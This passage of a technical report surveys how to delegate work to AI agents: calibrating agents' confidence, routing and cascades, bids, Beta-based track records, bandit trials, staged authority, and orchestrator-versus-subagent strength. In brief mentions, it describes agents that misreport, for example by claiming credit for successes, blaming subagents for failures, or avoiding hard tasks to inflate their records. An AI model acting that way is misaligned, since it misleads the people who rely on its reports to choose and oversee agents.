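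For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling to reduce the calibration error of a normal review to 0.01, compared with 0.30 from the bug hunt. A low calibration error alone doesn't show that an agent can tell its successes from its failures, because an agent that always states its average success rate also has an error near zero. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports a similar improvement, often from above 0.40 to below 0.03, but many of the corrected estimates ended up close to the average. That is appropriate if the original estimates contained little information, but it doesn't help a delegator choose.

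A single correction for all tasks can also miss errors that cancel out on average. In the escalation experiments, GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loan applications and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A delegator with enough results should fit a separate correction for each kind of task.

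*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic way to correct an agent's stated confidence using its past results. The method finds the 50 past tasks most similar to the new one in both content and stated confidence, and calculates the agent's success rate on them. It then shows the agent these records, asks for a new estimate and averages that estimate with the success rate. Because the correction depends on the task, it can improve discrimination as well as calibration.

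Skipping the 10% of agent tasks with the lowest confidence raised the success rate on the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points. Perfect confidence estimates could raise the rate by at most a ninth of its starting value, so only an agent that already succeeds at least 78% of the time could gain that much.

### Feedback, outside predictors and training

Telling models about their failures helps some of them. In the contract experiment, each model could see its earlier results, and the prompt warned that a failed contract was a sign of overconfidence. Profits rose greatly for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and its profit stayed near zero. The gains came mostly from accepting fewer contracts, since the models became only slightly better at telling which tasks they would complete. Every model still predicted success on more than half the tasks.

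An agent may not be the best predictor of its own success. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained two large models to predict which exam questions each of them would get right. Without seeing the answers, each model predicted the other's results about as well as its own. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the graded answers of eight models. Its predictions had an AUROC 0.265 higher than the much larger Llama3-70B's confidence in its own answers.

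The predictor transferred less well to a new set of questions, but recalibrating it on 5% of that set, roughly 700 graded answers, largely fixed its calibration. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports a similar result for behaviour in general. An outside model given a record of another model's past behaviour made predictions that had a correlation of 0.28 with what that model did, compared with 0.19 for the model's own predictions.

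A separate predictor can also use an agent's whole run. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) builds one from features such as the number of steps and how token probabilities change between them. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) reports that predictors with access to a model's internal activations had the best AUROC and Brier score in all nine combinations of model and environment. A delegator can't use these predictors with a model it can reach only through a company's interface. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes that a small model use a predictor of this general kind, trained on labelled past runs, to decide when to hand a task over midway.

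The agent itself can also be trained to predict its success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating confidence that matched the eventual outcome of a task. In simulated household tasks, this training cut the model's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate.

On recorded runs from three environments, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a predictor that used only the step number and output length did as well or better in two of the three, so part of that gain may come from tracking how long a run has taken. The trained agent could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing good from bad attempts at the same task. Its estimate is therefore more useful for assigning tasks than for deciding which of several attempts to keep.

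### Using a biased estimate

Suppose the shop's delegatee gets 60 of 100 changes right. It states at least 90% confidence on 60 of the 100 changes and gets 42 of those (70%) right. It gets 18 of the other 40 (45%) right. Its AUROC is about 0.62. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, the best estimates made before the work had a similar AUROC.

With the shop's costs and the better overseer, checked delegation is worthwhile above a success rate of about 65%. Delegating every change is worth 23 dollars per change, and the delegator doing them all itself is worth 30. If it delegates only the changes the delegatee is confident about and does the rest itself, the average rises to about 35 dollars. If the stated confidence perfectly separated successes from failures, the average would be 69 dollars, because the delegatee would get only changes it was sure to complete and the shop could skip the check.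 The weak estimate therefore provides about an eighth of the possible gain over the delegator doing everything itself, and asking for it costs almost nothing.

This assumes that the delegator is equally good at both groups of changes. If the changes the delegatee doubts it can make are also hard for the delegator, the gain is smaller. The record also has to be long enough. With 42 successes out of 60, the 95% confidence interval is about 57% to 80%, so the true rate might still be too low to justify delegating.

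The delegator used the 90% figure only to sort one agent's tasks into two groups and took each group's success rate from the record, so the figure did not have to be accurate. An overseer's confidence in its verdicts can be used the same way, with a human checking the least confident verdicts first. The method fails for an agent like Gemini 3 Pro, which gave nearly every task about a 99% chance of success before starting, because its estimates are too similar to sort the tasks. The method also gives no reason to prefer an agent that states 90% over one that states 80%, unless the delegator has a record for both.

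## Choosing the executing agent by prediction, bids and track record

A delegator choosing among several agents for a task has to compare their chances of success. It can predict those chances from the task, invite the agents to bid, or use their past results.

### Routers and cascades

A *router* picks one agent before any work begins. It estimates each candidate's chance of success and cost on the task, then chooses the one with the highest expected value. With the shop's figures and no overseer, an agent with success rate *p* is worth 400p − 300 − cost. Suppose the shop has two changes to make and two agents, a small one that charges 2 dollars and a strong one that charges 30:

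| | Small agent | Strong agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording of a button | 97% likely to succeed, worth $86 | 99% likely to succeed, worth $66 |
| Tax calculation | 60% likely to succeed, worth −$62 | 92% likely to succeed, worth $38 |

The router gives the wording to the small agent and the tax calculation to the strong one, which is worth 124 dollars in total, compared with 104 for using the strong agent for both. The strong agent is the better choice whenever its chance of success is more than 7 percentage points higher, because 28 dollars is 7% of 400.

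Sending the wording to the strong agent by mistake would waste 20 dollars, but sending the tax calculation to the small agent would lose 100. A router should therefore favour the strong agent when its prediction is uncertain.

Researchers usually write the rule without dollar amounts. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses (1 − λ)p − λc, where *c* is the cost on a common scale and λ is the weight on cost. If 30 dollars counts as a cost of 1, the shop's λ is about 0.07. At a λ of 0.5, a router would accept a 50-point drop in the chance of success to save 15 dollars. A delegator should therefore check what trade-off a benchmark's λ implies before copying it.

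A *cascade* gives each task to the cheap agent first and passes it on if the result looks doubtful. Suppose the shop's better overseer checks the small agent's work, and the strong agent redoes whatever it rejects. If the strong agent does as well on rejected tasks as on others, the cascade is worth about 127 dollars for the two changes, slightly more than the router earned, without any prediction. With the weaker overseer, which catches only 40% of errors, the cascade is worth 69 dollars, less than using the strong agent for everything.

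A router depends on its predictions, and a cascade depends on its check. The shop can also combine the two by sending the wording straight to the small agent and having the better overseer check the strong agent's tax calculation, for a total of about 134 dollars. A cascade is a poor choice for irreversible tasks if the check comes only after the cheap agent has acted.

### How much routing gains

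FrugalGPT (2023), an early cascade, calls models in order from small to large. RouteLLM (2024), an early router, chooses between one strong and one weak model and is trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

Later comparisons found only modest gains from routing. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on 21 datasets and 33 models. With a pool of 13 leading models, the best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, and the largest cost saving without loss of accuracy was 31.7%. Several routers did worse than always using GPT-5, and FrugalGPT struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The commercial router OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it chose from a different pool of models.

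Lu and colleagues compared 21 methods for routing questions to models on five benchmarks. The five best differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. One of the strongest simply looked up the most similar past questions and picked the model that had done best on them. The best routers still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an *oracle*, a hypothetical router given advance information about which models will succeed.

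Most of this gap came from questions that few models could answer. Lu and colleagues think that routers mainly learn which models are good overall, which is little help when the best model fails and a weaker one succeeds. Two of the best routers picked a correct model about a quarter of the time on questions that at most three of the 20 small models in Li and colleagues' pool answered correctly. Random choice would have been right at most 15% of the time. Ten times as much training data, larger text encoders and more thorough training together improved Lu and colleagues' routers by only 1.24 points on average.

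### How much of the gap is real

Luck can inflate an oracle's score. If three erratic agents each have an 80% chance of passing any task, at least one will pass on 99.2% of tasks. The oracle then appears 19 points better than any single agent, but no router could achieve any of that gain, because nothing about the task determines which agent will pass. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) describes this as a case of the *optimizer's curse*, the tendency of the highest of several noisy estimates to be an overestimate.

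Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, found an extreme case in five copies of a vision-language model that differed only in the random seed used in training. Sampling noise reproduced 0.096 of an apparent oracle gap of 0.113. Lu and colleagues found much less noise in one of their benchmarks, where about 93% of the gap remained after they ran each model ten times per question and took the majority result. The results probably differ because Lu and colleagues' models really did differ from each other.

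Even when agents differ in performance, it may be impossible to predict the difference from the task. *VidRouteBench* (2026) reports predictable differences between options for generating videos, but almost none between twelve closed models on another benchmark, RewardBench. The video options included cheap and expensive settings, and a router could learn when the cheap one was good enough for a request. A delegator may therefore gain more by choosing how much effort to pay for than by choosing between equally strong models. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) likewise distinguishes what an oracle could gain from what a router can be shown to gain.

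A router that considers only the type of task may capture most of the gain available from choosing among models. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, 294 questions of seven types in three languages, and ran everything twice. The best single model got 245 right in both runs, and for 29 of the rest, at least one other model was right. Assigning one model to each type of task in advance would recover 21 of those 29. The assignment Lee chose got 262 right, slightly fewer than the most accurate assignment, and cost $3.33 per run, compared with $7.69 for the best single model.

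The accuracy gain is weaker evidence than it looks because Lee chose the table and scored it on the same questions, with only 42 of each type. If all 14 models were equally good and made independent mistakes, picking the best one for each type would produce an apparent gain of five to six points by luck alone, and the actual gain was about six points. Real models share many mistakes, so luck probably explains less than this. The cost saving is much harder to explain by luck.

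Lee also found that 5.37% of the scores changed between the two runs with identical settings. A delegator that tests a router should therefore ignore a gain of a point or two unless it has repeated the test. A table by type of task is a sensible starting point, and a delegator should switch to a learned router only if the router beats the table on new tasks.

### Orchestrators that learn whom to choose

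An orchestrator has to choose an executor for each part of a task as it goes along. In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter model to do this. The model sets an intermediate goal, splits it into subtasks, assigns each to an executor, and sets the next goal once it has the results. It chooses executors based on profiles of their capability, cost and tools.

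The training repeats a task from the same point with different decisions and compares the outcomes to find out which decisions help. The orchestrator earns rewards for correct answers, low cost and plans that can be carried out. It beat the strongest alternative by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks.

The choice of executor depended on the kind of task. During training, the share of calls to the weaker, cheaper executor rose from 59% to 75% on mathematics problems but fell from 55% to 32% on simulated household tasks. Without the reward for low cost, token costs rose by between 24% and 82%.

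This evidence about matching skills to tasks is weaker than it might seem, because the main profiles only ranked two executors by strength and cost. In the example configuration, both executors are the same model, and the "stronger" one has twice the context window. The orchestrator may have learned when to pay for a stronger executor without learning which of two differently skilled executors suits a task.

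### Bids

A delegator that doesn't know the candidates well can invite them to bid. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) specified how computers working on a shared problem could distribute tasks by negotiation, and demonstrated the method on a distributed sensing problem. A computer with a task announces it, others that could do it send bids, and the announcing computer awards the task to one of the bidders.

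The shop's delegator might announce that it needs an agent with access to the payment code to repair a tax calculation by noon. Each agent that bids replies with its price, finishing time and estimated chance of success. The delegator can then compare the bids using the same formula a router uses. A bid can include facts that the delegator could not get otherwise, such as that the agent is busy or has just worked on the same files.

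The agents also choose among the announced tasks. Smith (1980), in *Applications of the Contract Net Framework*, describes this as mutual selection, with information passing in both directions. No central controller has to keep track of every agent.

The protocol works best when the bidders want the whole system to succeed. A selfish agent might bid for every task and then complete only the most profitable ones. As a remedy, Sandholm and Lesser proposed in 1995 to agree in advance on what an agent must pay if it withdraws.

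Even honest bids can be misleading. Agents tend to be overconfident, and choosing the most confident bidder makes this worse, especially when there are many bidders. Suppose every bidder has a true success rate of 80%, and their estimates are right on average but typically off by 10 points. The highest estimate will average about 91% with five bidders and about 97% with twenty, even though the winner is no more likely to succeed than the others.

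The delegator could penalize the bidder for failure. If an agent earns 40 dollars for a success and pays 160 for a failure, it should bid only if its chance of success is above 80%. This discourages an agent that knows it is likely to fail, but not one that wrongly believes it will succeed. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, models accepted losing contracts because they were overconfident. The penalty also has to matter to the agent or to whoever runs it.

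Agent descriptions can be useful when someone else has verified them. Liu and colleagues' orchestrator got better results when they added a capability attribute to the profiles. But the experimenters supplied those profiles, so we can infer little about how well agents' descriptions of themselves would work. An unverified claim such as "expert in tax software" is only a reason to give an agent a trial task before trusting it with the tax calculation.

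### Updating on a track record

A record of nine successes in ten tasks is weaker evidence than one of 90 in 100. The *Beta distribution* allows for this by describing how likely each possible success rate is. If the delegator starts by considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after *s* successes and *f* failures its estimate is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

| Record | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
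| --- | --- | --- |
| No tasks | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.82 to 0.94 |

Starting with all success rates equally likely is often too pessimistic. If the shop's previous coding agents mostly succeeded about 80% of the time, it could treat a new one as if it already had eight successes and two failures. A single failure would then lower the estimate from 80% to 73%. If all success rates started out equally likely, the same failure would lower the estimate from 50% to 33%, which is too large a drop for one task.

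Liu and colleagues use the same updating in their training. Their reward for a decision is the probability that its true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in the same number of attempts. One success in one attempt scores 0.83 and four in four scores 0.996, whereas a plain average would score them equally. Using the plain average lowered performance by 1.7 to 3.3 points. But two successes in four attempts already score 0.92, so the reward mostly separates decisions that sometimes work from those that never do. To rank good agents, a delegator should compare their estimated success rates directly.

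### Trying agents without a record

A delegator that always picks the agent with the best record may never discover a better one. This is a *multi-armed bandit problem*, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Giving a task to an untried agent provides information about that agent, but it may fail where a known agent would have succeeded.

Suppose the shop has an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and considers a new one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. It gives the new agent ten tasks and keeps it if at least nine succeed. On average, the trial yields three fewer successes than the current agent would achieve, because the new agent's expected success rate is only 50%. The shop can expect to make up this loss only if more than about 220 similar tasks follow. If it instead ends the trial at the first failure and keeps the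 new agent only after ten successes in a row, about 30 further tasks are enough.

If the shop stops a trial early, it will sometimes reject a very good agent. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten. If the shop has old tasks with known results, it should run the trial on those, where a failure does no harm.

Several standard methods decide when to experiment:

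- *ε-greedy* usually picks the agent with the best record, but picks a random one a small share of the time.
- *UCB1* adds a bonus to each agent's average, which is larger for agents with fewer tasks, and picks the highest total.
- *Thompson sampling* draws one possible success rate from each agent's Beta distribution and picks the agent with the highest draw.

UCB1 can experiment far too much when choosing an agent. It adds a bonus of √(2 ln n / m) to each agent's success rate, where *n* is the number of tasks so far and *m* is the number that agent has done, and picks the agent with the highest total. If one agent has succeeded on 90 of 100 tasks and another on 3 of 10, their totals are 1.21 and 1.27, so UCB1 gives the next task to the second agent. Thompson sampling would almost never choose that agent. When failures are serious, I would use Thompson sampling or a limited trial.

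### When a delegatee can pass the task on

Track records are harder to interpret if a delegatee can hand the task to another agent. *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* (Oren, 2023) gives an example. Agent *a* can delegate to *b* or *c*. Agent *b* can pass the task to *d* or *e*, while *c* can pass it only to *f*. If *b* chooses *d* and the task fails, and *c* chooses *f* and it succeeds, then *a* will trust *c* more, even though *e*, which has not been tried, may be the best of them all.

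Oren's remedy is to judge *b* by the agents it can reach. With Thompson sampling, each agent that might execute the task gets a random draw, and *b* gets the highest draw among the agents below it. In simulations on random networks of 10, 20 and 50 agents, this consistently beat ordinary Thompson sampling. The same change made UCB1 worse, because it led to even more experimenting. The change made almost no difference in networks with few choices.

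The method assumes that *a* can see the whole network and who did the work. It also gives *b* credit for having access to *e*, even if *b* keeps choosing *d*. A delegator that can't control the next choice should give more weight to what *b* does in practice.

Afanador, Baptista and Oren (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Recursive Delegation* that bandit methods work well when each option's success rate stays the same, but in recursive delegation the rates change because every agent is learning whom to choose at the same time. An agent may have failed in the past because it was still trying out bad subagents. A delegator therefore has to learn both how well each agent delegates and how well it executes.

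Their approach treats each handover as a game in which an agent either executes the task or passes it on, depending on which has the higher expected reward. The game ends when somebody executes. In an earlier simulation, Afanador, Oren and Baptista (2018), in *Delegating via Quitting Games*, compared this method with bandit methods over 1,000 trials, repeated 100 times:

| Method | Final chance of success | Average regret |
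| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation game | 93.1% | 7.1 |
| Gittins index | 91.0% | 20.9 |
| ε-greedy | 89.8% | 37.4 |
| UCB1 | 89.6% | 26.9 |

*Regret* is the reward lost by not always making the best choice. The *Gittins index* is the optimal rule for ordinary bandit problems, and the simulation used an approximation of it. The game's regret was much lower during learning, but its final advantage was only about two points. The test also wasn't perfectly equal, because the other methods ran on networks modelled on the game's final state. The agents were simulated and had simple rewards, so the results are weak evidence about language models.

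Somebody also has to decide which agent is responsible for a failure. If a task fails because the orchestrator wrote a bad brief, lowering the executor's record will make the next choice of executor worse. Oren notes that a delegatee may claim credit for a success without mentioning who did the work, and blame its own delegatee for a failure. A delegator should at least record who wrote the brief, who executed it and who approved the result.

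### How records mislead

An agent can get a good record by doing easy work. In this invented example, agent D is better at both kinds of task, but agent C has the better overall record:

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent C | 81 of 90 (90%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 85% |
| Agent D | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67% |

This can happen because C refuses hard tasks, or because a sensible delegator sends the hard tasks to its best agent. The delegator should keep separate records for easy and hard tasks, and occasionally assign a low-stakes task at random to compare the agents on similar work.

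A record also includes the overseer's mistakes. If the overseer accepts a share *a* of correct results and catches a share *d* of errors, the recorded success rate is

p·a + (1 − p)(1 − d)

With the shop's weaker overseer, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a recorded success rate of 88%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time has a recorded rate of 77.5%. The true difference of 30 points shrinks to about 10 in the record. Recording more tasks won't correct this, because it only makes the delegator more confident in the inflated rates.

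If the delegator knows *a* and *d*, it can solve the formula for *p*. This works only if the overseer is equally good at checking every agent. Otherwise, an agent whose mistakes look more plausible will get a better record than it deserves.

The third problem is that a company may change a model without renaming it. Suppose an agent with 90 successes in 100 tasks drops to a true success rate of 60%. After 20 more tasks, with 12 successes, the Beta estimate is still 84%. If the delegator instead gives each task 5% less weight than the one after it, the estimate falls to about 70%. But the delegator then never has more than about 20 tasks' worth of evidence, even if the agent hasn't changed. When the delegator can see the model's version, it is better to keep a separate full record for each version.

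### Reputation and trust

*Trust* here is one delegator's estimate of an agent, based on the delegator's own experience. *Reputation* combines the experience of many delegators. It provides far more evidence, but the evidence is about other delegators' tasks, which other overseers judged.

Suppose an agent has a public record of 950 successes in 1,000 tasks, but succeeded at only 4 of the 8 tasks it did for the shop. Pooling the records gives an estimated success rate of 95%, in which the shop's experience barely counts. The shop's own record gives 50%. Counting each public task as one hundredth of a shop task gives 72.5%.

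How much weight the public record deserves depends on how well such records have predicted the shop's results with other agents. If they have predicted well, the shop should give them more weight and check whether its own brief was the problem. An agent that can easily register under a new name can escape a bad record, so a lack of failures on a new account isn't much evidence that the agent is reliable.

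Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving less trusted agents tasks that need little private information. The shop could let a new agent write a function to round prices without giving it access to the order history.

### Granting authority in steps

A delegator can extend trust to a new agent in stages. The agent can first propose changes, then make reversible changes that an overseer approves, and then make reversible changes without approval. Irreversible actions should come last, if at all.

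The expected-value formula gives the minimum success rate that justifies each step. Delegating with the better overseer is worthwhile above about 65%, as before, but dropping the overseer is worthwhile only above about 96%. If the shop starts from a uniform Beta distribution and wants to be 95% sure that the agent's success rate exceeds the minimum, it needs to see 6 successes in a row for checked work and 71 for unchecked work.

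Those 71 results have to be actually correct. The better overseer would wrongly reject three or four of them, so somebody has to review its rejections. Somebody should also review a sample of the work it accepts, because it misses a fifth of the errors.

Success at one step may also be weak evidence of success at the next. An agent that has made 71 correct single-file edits hasn't shown that it can write to customers. The shop could let it email 100 customers before it emails 40,000, which would limit the damage from a mistake that no earlier task could have revealed.

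Authority should also be easy to withdraw. If the 72nd change fails, the shop's confidence that the agent succeeds more than 96% of the time falls from 95% to about 80%. The shop should then bring the overseer back, but the agent's earlier successes still count. Another 42 correct changes in a row would restore the shop's confidence to 95%, unless the failure was a sign that the model had changed.

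## Whether the delegating or the executing agent should be the stronger model

Suppose the shop can afford one strong agent and three weak ones for a large change to its website. One agent will split the job and write the briefs, and the other three will each do a part. Should the strong agent plan the work or do some of it?

If a job succeeds only when all four agents succeed, and one strong agent succeeds 95% of the time and three weak ones 80% each, the team's chance of success is 0.95 × 0.80³, or about 49%, whichever role the strong agent takes. The choice of role matters only where this calculation leaves something out. The strong agent's lead may be larger in one role, or a good plan may make everyone else's work easier. The roles may also use very different amounts of computation, so the strong model may cost more in one than the other.

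A team is *planner-limited* if a better orchestrator would help it most, and *executor-limited* if better subagents would. Experiments have found both.

### Experiments that favour a strong orchestrator

Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built teams from a single family of models, Qwen3, with between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters. An orchestrator split each question and passed the parts to three subagents, which searched the web, ran Python code or read files. The researchers could switch explicit reasoning on or off for each role. These are some of the teams' scores on the research tasks in GAIA:

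| Orchestrator | 1.7B subagents | 8B subagents | 32B subagents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B, no reasoning | 7.9% | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| 8B, with reasoning | 23.0% | 23.0% | 23.6% |
| 32B, with reasoning in both roles | 22.4% | 21.2% | 23.6% |

When Żywot and colleagues replaced the smallest subagents with ones nearly twenty times as large, a team led by an 8B orchestrator that reasoned solved one more task out of 165. They conclude that the orchestrator limits how well such teams perform.

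However, the gain came from reasoning, not from a larger orchestrator. When the orchestrator and its 8-billion-parameter (8B) subagents both reasoned, the 8B orchestrator scored 24.8% and the 32B one scored 21.2%. The experiment therefore supports turning on reasoning in the orchestrator but is weak evidence for using a larger one.

The reasoning orchestrator also delegated less, with average tool calls per question falling from 2.7 to 1.1. The size of the subagents can't matter much if the orchestrator hardly uses them, which may partly explain why the middle row varies so little.

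*OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) tested all 25 pairings of five models as orchestrator and specialist. The system manages energy use in buildings, with eleven specialist agents and 72 tools. A typical request might be to upgrade a heating system, run a simulation and compare the costs. Each pairing ran 53 such test cases under each of three ways of dividing the planning, for a total of 3,975 runs.

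Accuracy depended mainly on the orchestrator. When GPT-4o mini, the strongest model tested, was the orchestrator, small specialists did about as well as large ones. Better specialists helped little under a weak orchestrator, because it assigned them the wrong subtasks or assigned subtasks in the wrong order.

The scoring favours this result. It compares the agents, tools, order and parameters a team used with an expected list. In two of the three planning modes, the orchestrator chose the tools and parameters itself, so the scores mostly reflected the orchestrator's decisions. Executing agents would have had more opportunity to affect the result if they had needed to write difficult code or judge conflicting sources.

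Larger models also didn't always do better. The model with 4 billion parameters failed completely more often than the one with 1.7 billion, and the one with 30 billion sometimes did worse than the one with 9 billion. Jiang, Xu and Dong suggest that the mid-sized model tried to improve on plans without being able to, and that the largest one timed out on their hardware. They didn't test either explanation separately.

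In *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator can only delegate or submit a final answer. For each subtask, it writes an instruction, selects the relevant background, and picks the tools and model. With Gemini 3 Flash as both the delegating and the executing model, the system solved 80.0% of the GAIA benchmark. Changing only the orchestrator's model to Qwen3-8B reduced this to 57.0%.

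Weakening the subagents was nearly as harmful. With Gemini 3 Flash still as the orchestrator, the score was 67.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the subagent and 60.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures show that this team needed a good model in both roles, but not that the orchestrator matters more, because Qwen3-8B is much smaller than either subagent model.

The models' solo scores poorly predicted how well they worked as subagents for Gemini. In a simple single-agent setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 53.9% of GAIA and Gemini 3 Flash solved 49.1%. The team solved 71.5% with Claude subagents and 80.0% with Gemini subagents. One conjecture is that Gemini works better from briefs written by another copy of itself.

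Some orchestrators only combine results. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Lee, Yen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which eight copies of an agent attempt the same research task independently. An aggregator then reads their answers, searches the records of how they reached them, and writes a final answer. Replacing a 30-billion-parameter aggregator with a 229-billion-parameter one generally improved the results, with the eight agents unchanged. On one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, the aggregator got more questions right than the eight agents did, even when a question counted as right for the agents if any one of them answered it correctly. The aggregator had put together correct answers that no single agent had found.

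This supports using a strong model to combine results, the skill *SwarmBench* rated weakest. It provides no evidence about splitting tasks or writing briefs, because all eight agents got the same task.

### Experiments that favour strong executing agents

The clearest result in the other direction comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They paired a strong and a weak model from the same company and tried each as the orchestrator over three subagents. The teams answered 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which requires finding and combining information from several documents. Other teams had no orchestrator, and their three agents debated as peers and then voted.

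| Share of questions answered correctly | GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong orchestrator, strong subagents | 34% | 43% | 37% |
| Weak orchestrator, strong subagents | 21% | 42% | 23% |
| Strong orchestrator, weak subagents | 19% | 37% | 18% |
| One strong and two weak peers | 51% | 48% | 37% |

Teams with strong subagents scored 2 to 5 points higher than teams with a strong orchestrator in all three families. These differences are small for a test of 100 questions per team. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead is about −3 to 11 points.

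The two mixed teams also didn't cost the same. The team with strong subagents had three strong agents, each taking up to three steps in each of up to five rounds, while the team with a strong orchestrator had only one, which directed the rounds. The shop therefore can't tell from this comparison where to put a single strong agent.

Neither mixed team did as well as the team with the strong model in both roles. (One caption in the paper puts the all-Sonnet-4.5 team at 32%, which would mean the team with the weak orchestrator did better, but the paper's table of results implies 43%.) The lowest score, 17% correct, came from two strong models, Gemini 2.5 Pro directing GPT-5, so a difference in strength can't be the only reason mixed teams do badly.

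Removing the orchestrator changed the results more than changing which model filled the role. A team of one GPT-5 and two GPT-5 nanos scored 51% when they worked as peers, and about 20% when either model was the orchestrator. A delegator assigning a search task to a mix of models should therefore try a team without an orchestrator before deciding which model should lead.

In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divide the work of answering a question about a long document between two models. The compressor condenses the document into a short summary tailored to the question, and the predictor answers from that summary alone. A subagent that reads sources and reports back is a compressor, and an orchestrator that answers from its reports is a predictor.

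On LongHealth, a set of questions about fictional patient records, enlarging a Qwen2.5 compressor from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters raised accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the predictor from 70 to 405 billion raised it by at most 12%. On questions about company filings, the larger predictor raised accuracy by at most 1%. The larger compressor used only 1.3% more computation per summary than the smaller one, because its summaries were 4.6 times shorter.

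Information theory gives a reason to expect this. If *X* is the document, *Z* the summary and *Y* the answer, and the predictor sees only *Z*, then

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. A predictor may guess well from general knowledge, but it can't recover a blood test that the summary left out.

He and colleagues estimate I(X; Z) by comparing a summary's probability given its own document with its average probability across all the documents. A summary that would fit any patient scores close to zero. Larger compressors scored higher, and the information per word of summary predicted the whole system's performance well.

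About 36% of the compressors' errors were wrong answers, 33% were summaries with no answer, and 30% were missing details. An orchestrator that can ask again may recover from a missing answer, but it is less likely to notice a wrong one because the summary looks complete.

The comparison between the roles isn't quite fair, because the compressors were at the small end of the range and the predictors at the large end. The gains from a bigger predictor mostly flattened somewhere between 8 and 70 billion parameters. A 1-billion-parameter predictor might have benefited from an upgrade as much as the compressors did. The safest conclusion is that a delegator shouldn't give the reading to a very small model.

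### How much the structure of the team matters

The role swaps were a small part of the study by Kim, Gu and colleagues. Their main experiment tested five structures using nine models and six benchmarks, in 260 configurations. The structures were a single agent, an orchestrator with subagents, peers that debate, independent agents whose outputs were simply joined, and a hybrid in which an orchestrator's subagents could also talk to each other.

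| Average success | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

The financial questions split naturally among agents. One could read the news, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the effect on the company's operations. In the Minecraft tasks, a single agent could craft an object by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The multi-agent team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although both were immediately available, and only the third agent did necessary work.

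Structures in which agents compared results made fewer factual errors, by 22.7% on average and 31.4% on the financial questions. Independent agents made slightly more errors than a single one. The effect differed by type of error:

| Type of error | Single agent | Independent agents | Peers | Orchestrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
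| Accumulated calculation errors | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Omitting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Misunderstanding between agents | none | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

An orchestrator was most useful for catching omissions, which makes sense because it sees all the reports. The hybrid had the most misunderstandings, at 12.4%, and made more calculation errors than a single agent.

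Fewer factual errors did not lead to more completed tasks. The average success rate across the six benchmarks was 46.6% for a single agent, 46.3% with an orchestrator, 47.7% for peers, 45.2% for the hybrid and 37.0% for independent agents. Dividing the work apparently caused about as many failures as the cross-checking prevented.

Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and an orchestrator only 4.4 times. These figures use the tokens in the agents' records to estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, rather than the increase in failed tasks. The paper reports that teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent.

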